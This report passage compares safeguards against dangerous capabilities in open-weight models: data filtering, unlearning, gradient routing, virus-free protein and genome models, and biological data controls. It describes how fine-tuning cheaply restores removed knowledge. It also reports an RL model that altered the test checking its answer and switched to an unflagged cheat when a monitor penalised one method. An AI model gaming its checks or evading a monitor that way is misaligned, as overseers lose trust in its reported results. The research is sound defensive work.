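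Glarou and Jaggi used the same threshold as Rathi and Radford, and their results show how low it is. They also tested a method between filtering and unlearning. After filtering out medical documents, they used the most medical of them as examples of what not to learn, taking one step of gradient ascent on them after every 50 steps of normal pretraining. The table shows how many tokens of medical papers, in millions, each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one.

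| Parameters | Document filter | Document filter, then RMU | Token filter | Document filter with suppression during pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

Adding RMU to a filtered model increased the effort needed for recovery by only a third to a half. Suppression during pretraining increased it twentyfold in the largest model, with little effect on performance on general text. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that gradient ascent does less damage during pretraining than in a finished model because normal training continues between the ascent steps and keeps rebuilding useful abilities.

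The twentyfold gain is less robust than it looks. By the end of a longer attack, the suppressed model was no better protected on medical exam questions than the token-filtered one. Also, 2.09 million tokens is only about 20 books' worth of text, or 0.01% of the model's pretraining data.

### Whether computing or data is the barrier

Training for ten thousand steps costs very little. Aaron Maiwald and colleagues estimate the cost in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, which also reports that fine-tuning restored what filtering had removed from protein models. O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two H200 processors. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a single full run would take close to 10 processor-hours, or $50 at $5 an hour, and conclude that someone could reverse the safeguard for less than $100.

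This estimate assumes the model had recovered by the end of the longest test, but full recovery might take longer. The models were also small. With the same amount of text, a model 100 times larger would need roughly 100 times as much computing, which would cost about $5,000. Neither correction would make recovery too expensive for a determined individual, so the cost of computing alone is a weak barrier.

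O'Brien and colleagues don't dispute this, but they think suitable text is the scarce part. They base their guess of tens of thousands of dollars on the $200,000 spent on WMDP, and they expect text on real weapons to be harder to put together than text on a harmless stand-in. Maiwald and colleagues partly agree. Their estimate assumes a suitable dataset is already available, and they add that some people may lack the skill to fine-tune a model at all.

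The $200,000 is a poor guide to the cost of the text, though, because it also paid for experts to write and check thousands of questions. The fine-tuning tests used published research papers. The knowledge may also need to be restored only once, since anyone who restores it to an open-weight model can share the result.

How scarce the text is probably depends on the subject. If a few well-known papers cover it, they are easy to assemble. If nobody has published it, the model would not have learned it from the web, and filtering adds nothing. The data barrier should be highest for knowledge that is public but scattered over so many documents that it takes an expert to choose what matters. O'Brien and colleagues note that nobody yet understands how the effort put into a dataset relates to how well it restores a capability. An experiment that gave novices and experts the same budget to assemble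 text on a harmless stand-in subject would help settle the dispute.

The argument about data applies only to filtered models. Someone who fine-tunes a filtered model has to supply the missing facts, so the model learns little that this person could not already find. An unlearned model still contains those facts. In Deeb and Roger's test, training on some facts brought back others that the testers had held back, and in the test with encyclopedia articles, nobody supplied any dangerous text. A novice could therefore fine-tune an unlearned model and recover facts they did not supply.

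### Choosing between them

| | Filtering before training | Unlearning a finished model | Unlearning followed by distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time of decision | Before pretraining, based on a forecast | After testing the model | After testing the model |
| Cost to the developer | Under 1% of training compute, but correcting a mistake may mean retraining | A short round of fine-tuning | 60% to 80% of the compute for retraining, at the strongest setting |
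| What restores the knowledge | Text on the subject and about $50 of computing, for a model with 6.9 billion parameters | Often a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, sometimes on harmless text | In small models, about as much fine-tuning as after filtering |
| How the developer can reverse it | Train on the missing text, or supply it when needed | Go back to the saved original | Go back to the saved original |
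| Side effects | Little change on general tests, but harmless text near the subject is lost | Damage to neighbouring subjects, such as introductory virology | MMLU 4.88% lower in the one realistic test |

For a developer that plans to publish the weights, filtering the training data is clearly the better choice if it can decide before training. If it has already trained the model, it could apply unlearning and then distil the model, especially if it already planned to distil it to cut running costs. Unlearning alone gives little protection against anyone who can fine-tune the published model.

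The case for unlearning is stronger when the weights are closed. Users can't fine-tune the model unless the developer offers that as a service, so the main risk is what they can get out of it with prompts. Circuit breaking did about as well as filtering against prompt attacks, and developers can add it after a test reveals a problem that nobody forecast. It also helps when a user puts dangerous papers in the prompt, where filtering fails. O'Brien and colleagues got the best overall results by using both. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models much harder to exploit when the prompt included a series of worked questions and answers before the real question.

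## Storing a capability in parts of the model that can be removed

If a developer filters virology out of its training data, the resulting model won't have that knowledge for a vaccine laboratory that needs it. Gradient routing is meant to avoid this by training on all the data and storing what the model learns about virology in weights that the developer can later remove.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced the method. In ordinary training, the model makes a prediction, and the training program calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error. These values are called gradients, and the program uses them to adjust each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Gradient routing sets some gradients to zero, depending on the text the model is reading, so that the corresponding weights don't change.

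### One training step

Suppose a model has only two weights: r, which the developer will keep, and f, which it can remove. The prediction is r + f, and training moves each weight it updates by half the error. If r is 2, f is 1, and the right answer to a dangerous example is 5, the prediction of 3 is too low by 2. Ordinary training would raise both weights by 1, so r would still hold part of what the model learned after f was deleted. Gradient routing would raise only f, so r would stay at 2.

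*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) develops a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which has a rule for each of three kinds of text. The table shows the rules applied one after another.

| Text | Right answer | Prediction | Weights updated | r afterwards | f afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marked dangerous | 5 | r + f = 3 | f | 2 | 2 |
| Marked harmless | 4 | r = 2, with f switched off | r | 3 | 2 |
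| Unmarked | 6 | r + f = 5 | Both | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The rule for harmless text teaches the model to manage without f. When training ends, the developer sets f to zero.

If the unmarked text was dangerous, half of what the model learned from it went into r, and deleting f doesn't remove that half. In real models the share can be much smaller. Cloud and colleagues trained a model while routing only the word "California" to one position in its internal activity. Afterwards, "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were also associated with that position, although nobody had routed them. Their explanation, which they call absorption, is that once the removable part is good at a subject, it also helps predict unmarked text on that subject, leaving less error for the other weights to learn from.

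The same team tried to remove virology from a model with 0.7 billion parameters by routing 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus" and "genome". Deleting the removable part at first made the model worse at everything, so they repaired it with a little ordinary training and then retrained it on two virology texts. Its loss on virology papers was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.03 higher on ordinary web text. The virology figure barely changed when they excluded the 20 routed words and fragments.

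### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They marked the articles that Wikipedia's own classifier labelled as biology (3.7% of the text). The removable part consisted of one of the 32 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer.

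SGTM was compared with two filters. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table shows the compute penalty, which is how much less compute an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss. For biology, a higher penalty is better.

| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
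| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | About 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | About 95% | 67% | −15% |

The filters have negative penalties for general knowledge because the team replaced the missing articles with more text on other subjects. The paper also reports a 6% penalty for SGTM on general knowledge.

At the same loss on other subjects, SGTM had a higher loss on biology than either filter, so Shilov and colleagues conclude that it offers a better trade-off. That comparison includes filtered models from earlier in training as well as finished ones. A developer choosing among the finished models might reasonably prefer the weak filter, which removed nearly as much biology knowledge and did far less damage to knowledge of medicine and chemistry. The small difference in biology may still matter, because an ordinary model needs 5% of its training to match the weakly filtered model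 on biology but only 1% to match the SGTM model, and a larger model might learn much more from the biology left in medical articles.

### Mislabelled text

SGTM's advantage is clearer when the labels are poor. In a second experiment, the team trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove the models' knowledge of Spanish. They deliberately left some of the Spanish stories unlabeled, as a classifier with imperfect recall would.

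When about 144 million tokens of Spanish, a fifth of the total, were left unmarked, the model learned as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens. This means less than 1% of the unmarked material leaked into the weights that the developer keeps. With filtering, the model would have learned from all the unmarked material. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. When the labels were perfect, filtering worked slightly better than this method.

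These models were tiny, and Spanish is much easier to tell from English than dangerous biology is from ordinary biology. The unmarked stories were also a random sample of the Spanish ones, whereas the texts a real classifier misses may be similar to each other. If none of the marked text covers a particular laboratory technique, the removable part may not absorb it.

### Recovery, and the quality of the full model

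Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned the Wikipedia models on a mixture of biology and other text. A model treated with the unlearning method RMU matched the ordinary model's biology loss after 50 steps. The weakly filtered model took 325 steps, and the strictly filtered model and the SGTM model took 350. In those 350 steps, the SGTM model trained on 92 million tokens of biology, about two thirds as much as the original data contained.

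Part of that resistance could have come from SGTM's slightly worse general knowledge. In a comparison at equal general knowledge, SGTM took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model. Its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that deletion had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

The version with the removable part still in place was more disappointing, because its compute penalty on biology was 85%. An approved biologist would have received a model with little knowledge of biology. Loosening the separation, mainly by letting biology text update more of the shared weights, cut that penalty to 30%, but it also lowered the penalty after deletion from 99% to 88%. A developer that wants one version to have biology knowledge and the other to lack it therefore has to accept less complete removal.

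### Several subjects in one model

Roland and colleagues designed their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), to provide both versions. Each layer has a large core, which is always on, and a small module for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is

core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + … + m₄ × module₄(h)

where h is the layer's input and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology papers, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. Training always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time, half the time in the main experiment. On general text, one module chosen at random is sometimes on, so that the core learns to work with or without it.

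The main experiment used 800-million-parameter models and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and code in the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The subjects made up 1% of the training text, and each module was about 6% of the model's size. Further runs used models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

The compute ratio measures how well a model performs on a subject. A ratio of 0.8 means that the model predicts the subject as well as an ordinary model did after 80% of its training. GRAM's ratios closely matched those of separately filtered models, both on the subjects it kept and on those it removed. Training the five filtered models took five times as much computing as training GRAM.

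The team's most detailed figures come from a smaller experiment, in which they trained models with 26 million parameters on children's stories and treated topics such as alien encounters as sensitive. MaxEnt is the maximum-entropy form of unlearning.

| Method | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
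| MaxEnt | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

In one sample story, a boy hears a strange whirring outside his home. He meets a small glowing alien when the alien module is on, and finds robots working in the fields when it is off.

GRAM matched filtering, but neither removed much. A ratio of 0.77 still indicates substantial capability, and GRAM's ratio on the removed subjects was still 0.69 in a 200-million-parameter model trained on the dual-use subjects. The core's educational web text probably covered some virology. As with filtering, the ratios on removed subjects fell as models grew, so GRAM may look stronger at commercial sizes.

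The fine-tuning test on the dual-use subjects was also mild. The attacker had about 0.5 million tokens per subject, whereas restoring biology to the SGTM model took 92 million. Roland and colleagues say a better-equipped attacker should expect to recover some of the knowledge, as with filtering.

GRAM did much better than filtering when half the training text had no labels. Its ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for filtering, while its ratio on general text was slightly lower (0.96 against 0.99). The 5-billion-parameter result is less informative than the model's size suggests, because it comes from a single run and the team had changed how it combined gradients without adjusting another setting to match. This made the model better at virology than intended when the module was on.

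A simpler method did about as well as GRAM when the labels were complete. It involved training a core on filtered data, freezing it, and then training a small add-on for each subject. But performance generally fell when several add-ons were on at once. GRAM's modules worked together even though the model had never trained with all of them on, so four modules can provide 16 combinations of subjects.

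### What changes for the developer

A developer that filters its training data has to decide before training whether anyone will get the capability. If it uses removable modules instead, it can train once, give the public the model without the virology module, and give approved laboratories the whole model. The copy without the module resists fine-tuning about as well as a filtered model, so "never train" is no longer the only option that provides this resistance. The forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* argues for routing because of this flexibility and because it tolerates mislabelled data.

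The developer also relies less on its forecast. It still has to predict which subjects could be dangerous, but it can test the same model with the module on and off to see how dangerous it is before deciding who gets access to those subjects. If the danger turns out to be small, the developer can turn the module on for everyone. Partial access may also be possible, since Roland and colleagues found that raising m gradually from 0 to 1 restored a subject smoothly without affecting general text.

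A developer that deletes the module before publishing the weights could still keep the full model for approved users on its own computers.

A removable module also changes the net-benefit calculation. In the worked example with invented numbers, withholding the pathogen ability from a closed model prevented $60 million of expected damage a year but cost $200 million in lost uses. Suppose approved users account for three quarters of those uses. Giving them the module reduces the loss to $50 million, so withholding it from everyone else becomes worthwhile. But if theft and dishonest approved users bring back a quarter of the expected damage, withholding prevents only $45 million of damage, which is less than the $50 million it costs.

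### Theft, the choice of subjects, and leaks

The most serious objection is that the model could be stolen. A thief who copies a complete GRAM model gets its removable capabilities too, such as virology, which nobody could steal if the developer had never trained a model on them. Because the modules are small, a developer could keep them on fewer and better-guarded machines than the core, and a thief who took only the core would have something close to a filtered model. But the module must be on the same machines as the core whenever an approved user needs it. A flat ban on training the capability would rule out this arrangement.

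The developer also has to choose the subjects in advance, so it can't remove a dangerous subject that nobody thought to mark. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) partly avoid this problem in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles and gave each article its own random selection of 100 units from a shared pool of 8,000. Facts that appear in only one article tend to be stored in that article's units, and facts that recur across articles tend to be stored in units that are always on. The developer can therefore choose which articles to remove after training. Turning off an article's units removed most facts found only in that article and preserved facts it shared with others.

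This works better for removing one article at a publisher's request than for removing a dangerous subject. If several papers contain the same facts about a pathogen, those facts would remain in the model after any one of the papers was removed. To remove the whole subject, the developer would again have to choose it in advance and group those papers before training.

A developer that recognises a danger partway through training may still benefit from starting SGTM then, though whatever the model had already learned would remain in the shared weights. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) used SGTM for different fractions of training but did not delete the removable part. Models trained with SGTM for at least the last 60% of training kept biology clearly more separate from other subjects than those trained with it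 for less. With two of the three unlearning methods tested, unlearning biology afterwards did about a quarter as much damage to other knowledge as in an ordinary model.

GRAM also deliberately lets dangerous text update the core some of the time, because the model learns the subject better that way, but this can leave dangerous knowledge in the core. In the story experiment, never updating the core on sensitive topics gave a ratio of 0.69 on removed topics and 0.88 on kept ones. Always updating it gave 0.89 and 1.04. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, warns that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. Cyberattack skills are a likely example.

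Roland and colleagues did not test whether the separation survives post-training, but routing can at least work at that stage. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic game in which it could cheat by altering the test that checked its answer. A monitor recognised only one way of cheating. When the team penalised that method, the model learned another and used it in about 26% of attempts. When they instead routed the flagged attempts into an add-on and deleted it after training, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero. The game was simple, and cheating is a tendency rather than a capability, but a developer might use the same approach to confine an attack skill learned through reinforcement learning.

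### Use in released models

No developer has said that it used gradient routing in a large released model. Anthropic says it has not applied GRAM to any Claude model, and has not tested it at the scale of its leading models or in a production training system. Roland and colleagues expect that doing so would take significant effort and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid.

AE Studio, which developed GRAM with Anthropic, reports in its newsletter *GRAM momentum edition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the research as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. The largest GRAM model so far has 5 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens, roughly a sixtieth of Olmo 3's pretraining data.

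## Protein and genome models trained without viruses

Filtering the training data is already the usual safeguard for published models of proteins and DNA. These models help biologists study disease and design medicines, but some of the same capabilities could help someone alter a virus, so developers have left viruses out of the training data for several of them.

### What the models do

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, using a different letter for each of the 20 standard amino acids. A protein language model trains on millions of these strings. The training program hides some of the letters, and the model learns to fill them in from the rest. Genome models are trained similarly on DNA. Evo 2, for example, learns to predict the next letter of a genome, as a language model does with tokens.

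To predict well, a model has to learn which changes evolution tolerates, so researchers can use it to judge a mutation that nobody has tested. They hide one position in a protein and compare two probabilities:

score = log p(new amino acid) − log p(original amino acid)

If the model gives the original amino acid a probability of 30% and the new one 3%, the score is −2.3, which suggests the mutation harms the protein. The same method could help someone look for mutations that a virus would tolerate.

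Some models can also write new sequences. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) reports that Evo 2 generated DNA resembling a whole mitochondrial genome, a small bacterial genome and a yeast chromosome. In August 2026, The New York Times reported that scientists at the Arc Institute, where much of the Evo 2 team works, had used AI to design viruses never seen in nature. The scientists made the viruses, which infected bacteria. Viruses of this kind don't infect people, but the result shows that AI can design a working virus.

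Developers usually release these models with open weights. The Evo 2 team published the model's weights, code and training data so that other researchers could examine and build on it. Biological models are also much smaller than the leading language models, which makes them easier to share and modify.

Developers who release a model openly can't use safeguards that depend on controlling the server. *Protein Set Transformer* notes one such safeguard, a block on some viral proteins in the web version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Refusal training is also a poor fit for a model that receives a string of DNA letters, because the string doesn't show the user's purpose.

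### Evo 2 and ESM3-open

Brixi and colleagues trained Evo 2, a genome model with up to 40 billion parameters, on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. They excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants) but kept viruses that infect bacteria. They say they wanted to avoid spreading the ability to manipulate and design viruses that cause human disease.

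The exclusion seems to have worked on the model as released. Evo 2 predicted the genomes of eukaryotic viruses badly, and its scores for mutations in human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements. When Brixi and colleagues tried to make it produce proteins from human viruses, the results were effectively random. However, they had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so nobody knows how well the model would have done with the viruses included. They also warned that further training for a specific task might get around the exclusion.

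ESM3-open is a protein model with 1.4 billion parameters from EvolutionaryScale. According to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company removed virus-related training data and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It removed anything that closely resembled a listed sequence, 10.6 million sequences in all. Because users can also prompt the model with keywords describing a protein's function, the company deleted 14% of the keywords, including those for viruses and toxins.

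EvolutionaryScale did train a second model on unfiltered data, with the same amount of computing. It tested how well each model's ranking of mutations agreed with laboratory results, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. On viral proteins, the filtered model scored 0.17 and the unfiltered model 0.28. On other proteins, they scored 0.45 and 0.46. A researcher would score about 0.17 using a standard table of amino-acid substitutions, without knowing anything about the particular protein family.

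The filter did much less damage to the model's ability to predict the structures of viral proteins. Accuracy fell only from 0.60 to 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model could still predict these structures fairly well, possibly because the physical rules that determine a protein's shape apply to all proteins.

### The effect at five model sizes

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* gives the most detailed evidence on this kind of filtering. Maiwald and colleagues used the design of ESM-2, an older and widely used protein model, and trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their full training set had about 49.5 million proteins. They defined six nested groups to exclude, numbered from the widest to the narrowest:

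| Tier | What it contains | Share of training set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | All viral proteins and any others that closely resemble them | 4.77% |
| 1 | All viral proteins | 0.88% |
| 2 | Viruses that infect eukaryotes | 0.26% |
| 3 | Viruses that infect humans | 0.11% |
| 4 | Human viruses on government control lists | Used only for testing |
| 5 | Influenza A | Used only for testing |

The team trained a filtered model for each of tiers 0 to 3, except at the largest size, where it used only the two widest tiers. It compared filtered and unfiltered models on three tasks. The first was filling in hidden amino acids, measured by loss. The second was predicting the effects of mutations, measured by agreement with laboratory rankings, as in the ESM3-open test. The third was contact prediction, which is predicting which distant parts of a protein's chain touch when it folds.

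The table shows the effect of removing all viral proteins (tier 1) on the first two tasks.

| Parameters | Increase in loss on viral proteins | Change in mutation score on viral proteins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

On non-viral proteins, loss changed by no more than 0.008 at any model size, and mutation scores changed by less than 0.009. Contact prediction got worse on viral proteins, by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million parameters and 2.8 points at 3 billion, but improved slightly on non-viral proteins in the largest model.

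Filtering therefore did more damage to viral skills in larger models, as in the experiments on language models. The main reason is that the unfiltered models improved faster with size. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered model's mutation score on viral proteins rose by 0.196, while the filtered model's rose by 0.071, about a third as much.

The differences are moderate in absolute terms. An increase in loss of 0.173 means the typical probability the model gives the correct amino acid is about 16% lower. The effect might be greater in a fully trained model, because the gap was still growing when the team stopped training, at less than a third of the steps used for the original ESM-2. The team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

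Wider filters reduced viral capabilities more, but with diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, tier 0 removed 42 times as many proteins as tier 3, but the resulting increase in loss on viral proteins was only 1.6 times as large. Neither filter changed performance on other proteins much, so a developer loses little by choosing the wider one, at least on these measures.

### Retroviruses and influenza

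The average of −0.124 conceals large differences between families of viruses. Here are the changes in mutation score for four families in the 3-billion-parameter model:

| Family | Laboratory datasets | Change in mutation score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retroviruses, such as HIV | 6 | −0.342 |
| Flaviviruses and relatives, such as dengue | 3 | −0.294 |
| Influenza-type viruses | 9 | −0.018 |
| One family of bacterial viruses | 5 | −0.010 |

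Retroviruses are the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues are confident that filtering had any effect. The result for flaviviruses comes from three datasets, and its margin of error includes zero. By simple arithmetic, the six retrovirus datasets account for a little over half of the total decline across all 31 viral datasets. Without them, the average change would be about −0.07. In the loss results, retroviruses accounted for an even larger share, about 78% of the damage among the families with enough data to measure.

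Part of the explanation is that filtering can only remove what a model would otherwise have learned. The unfiltered models predicted retroviruses much better than any other viral family, and in the larger models, filtering generally worsened predictions more for families that the unfiltered model predicted well.

This filter provided almost no measurable protection where pandemic influenza is the concern, raising the 650-million-parameter model's loss on influenza A proteins by just 0.008. ESM-2 is weaker on viruses than other protein models are, so the unfiltered version may have had little skill with influenza to lose. Its training data includes only one representative from each group of similar proteins, which could reduce a large number of recorded influenza strains to a few examples. If the unfiltered model did have little skill to lose, filtering might have a much larger effect on a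 better model that had learned influenza.

Alternatively, a model may be able to judge influenza mutations from rules it learned on non-viral proteins, in which case filtering out viruses would do little even in a better model. Some evidence supports this, since filtering harmed predictions of whether a viral protein holds its shape less than it harmed predictions of how well the protein functions. A developer would have to test its own model on influenza separately, because a good average could come entirely from retroviruses.

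### What it costs to put the viruses back

Maiwald and colleagues also fine-tuned their filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed. They counted a model as recovered when it matched an unfiltered model of the same size. The table converts their computing estimates into dollars at their assumed price of $4 an hour for an H100 processor. The figures are ranges because the team tested the models only at intervals.

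| Parameters | Cost to recover prediction of viral proteins | Cost to recover mutation scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 million and 35 million | Under $0.15 | Under $0.50 |
| 150 million | $1 to $1.50 | Under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14 to $15 | $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 | $16 to $23 |

Larger models needed more data to recover, although the team had expected them to need less because they learn more from each example. They did learn faster, but they had a bigger gap to close. Going from 650 million to 3 billion parameters multiplied the cost of the first kind of recovery by roughly three to six. If each further increase by the same proportion multiplied the cost by five, recovery would still cost only about $10,000 for a model with 300 billion parameters, far larger than any of these.

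At 650 million parameters, recovery raised loss on non-viral proteins by between 0.011 and 0.026. This was a larger change than filtering had caused, but it was very small compared with the gain on viruses and would hardly matter to someone interested only in viruses.

These costs leave out the work of finding the sequences. Maiwald and colleagues think that is reasonable for protein models because most of the relevant data is already public. O'Brien and colleagues hoped the difficulty of getting data would be the main barrier protecting filtered language models, but that barrier is mostly absent for protein models.

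Training on non-viral data also closed part of the gap. The team fine-tuned the most heavily filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements from non-viral proteins alone, and its mutation score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score, though on a separate collection of viral tests it closed 33%. An unfiltered model given the same extra training stayed well ahead.

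The warning about Evo 2 also proved correct. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, report that after researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on human viruses, it became better at predicting other human viruses and at predicting which variants of the virus that causes Covid would escape immunity. There is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, so these results don't show whether the model recovered completely.

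None of these tests measures danger directly. Maiwald and colleagues point out that no benchmark yet links a change in such scores to a change in the risk of a biological attack. Even if someone restores the capability that filtering removed, the model might still be of little use to an attacker who lacks a laboratory or the skill to work in one.

An attacker might also start with a model trained on unfiltered data. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* presents LucaVirus, a model built for virology, and says that technical and biosafety problems have limited the use of the ESM and Evo models in that field. Withholding viral data thus hindered legitimate researchers, some of whom responded by training their own models.

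The developers of such models have given reasons to consider them safe. *Protein Set Transformer* points out that only 0.2% of the viruses in its model's training data infect humans. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale*, whose models did train on human pathogens, argues that they are less risky than Evo because they learn to fill in hidden positions rather than write whole sequences. ESM3 weakens that argument, because it also trained by filling in hidden positions and can design new proteins by doing so repeatedly.

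### Restricting the data

If anyone can undo a filter with public data and $80, one response is to make the data harder to get. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on biological data at a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. Bloomfield and colleagues have since proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, argues for data controls.

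| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers most biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species, survive outdoors or avoid detection | Accredited users |
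| BDL-3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause disease or resist immunity and medicines | Approval of each use |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural ones | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, researchers would work inside a secure computing environment. They would send their code to the data, and only results that had passed a check could leave. The weights of models trained on the most hazardous data would also have to stay inside, so developers could not publish them.

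A new Pathogen Data Board, independent of the agencies that fund research, would write the rules, which would apply to private companies as well as to scientists with government grants. Researchers would classify their own data before collecting it, a committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline, and researchers could appeal.

The argument for restricting data is that computing is cheap and widely available, while good biological data is expensive and takes expertise to produce. Bloomfield and colleagues add that developers could publish filtered models with less worry if the data needed to restore a capability were controlled. The Maiwald study gives this some support. Its models mostly needed data from a viral family to perform well on that family, and filtering out some families had little effect on performance on the others. Maiwald and a coauthor, Oliver Crook, also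 helped write the BDL proposal, so the study isn't an entirely independent test.

However, the proposal covers only newly created data. The viral sequences that Maiwald and colleagues used to restore their models are already public, so the controls can't make them scarce, and most would belong in BDL-1 even if they were new. The controls could be more effective at the upper levels, which cover laboratory measurements of what particular mutations do, especially for measurements nobody has made yet.

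How much this would help depends on whether models need such measurements. Bloomfield and colleagues assume they do, but acknowledge that several models already predict how well viruses function from sequences alone. If larger models can generalise this way, the levels would need revising. BlueDot's *Build biological data access controls* argues that controls could gain meaningful time, but says nobody is doing the experiments that would confirm it.

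NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends restricting access to the models themselves, based on how risky a tool is and whether a user can show a legitimate purpose. This would work even where the training data is public, but only for models that developers have not already released.

### Objections from open science

Open data lets scientists check one another's work and build on it quickly, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that most of it should stay open. They also describe problems with existing access controls. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide who may see human genetic data, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary. The proposed deadlines and appeals are meant to prevent such delays and arbitrary decisions, but secure computing environments large enough to train AI models would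 be expensive, and small laboratories would depend on Congress to pay for one.

The definitions could also cause trouble because they rely on a phrase that Bloomfield and colleagues criticise elsewhere. They object that existing rules are vague in asking scientists what they "reasonably anticipated" an experiment would produce, but their own levels use the same phrase to describe what an AI system might learn from data. They leave it to the Board to replace the phrase with specific lists of viruses, types of data and quantities.

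*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia, praises the proposals but asks how they would have worked in the first days of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This would help once officials had recognised the outbreak, but researchers would also want older data on related viruses, which the exemption might not cover. Data published during an emergency also stays public afterwards, and the exemption would release the most information about viruses that had just caused a pandemic.

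Restricting data can also make models harder to judge from outside. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that when companies or governments hold datasets nobody else can inspect, outsiders can't easily evaluate what a model trained on them might do. Restrictions in a single country are also limited, because data published in one country is available in all of them. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that their system would work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopted similar rules.

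## Testing whether the capability is really absent

A developer that has filtered, unlearned or deleted a capability still has to check whether the model lacks it. A low score on a test of the subject, the obvious evidence, doesn't prove that the ability is absent, because the test may measure something else or the tester may have prompted the model poorly. A model that can't do a task may also succeed once someone gives it a search tool or a few hours of training.

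A model can appear to lack a capability only because it refuses to use it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before its release. The release version scored zero on one set of open-ended biology questions because it refused to answer. After the team trained it to comply and to do well at biology, it beat human experts on the same questions.

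### What a WMDP score measures

Random guessing scores about 25% on WMDP, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on its biology part. Their model trained on the most heavily filtered data scored 39.9%, lower than this rule. A model that knows no biology can therefore look knowledgeable. An unlearning method can also appear to have removed knowledge when it has only made the model worse at multiple-choice tests.

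To find the questions with shortcuts, the team showed three other language models the answer choices without the questions. The models scored between 50% and 55%. One of them had a training cutoff before WMDP's publication, so memorised answers probably don't explain its score. The team dropped the 405 questions that all three models got right, leaving 868. These figures imply that the models averaged about 30% on the remaining questions from the choices alone, so most of the shortcuts they used had gone, though a different model might find others.

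| Model | All questions | The 405 dropped | The 868 kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Stronger filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

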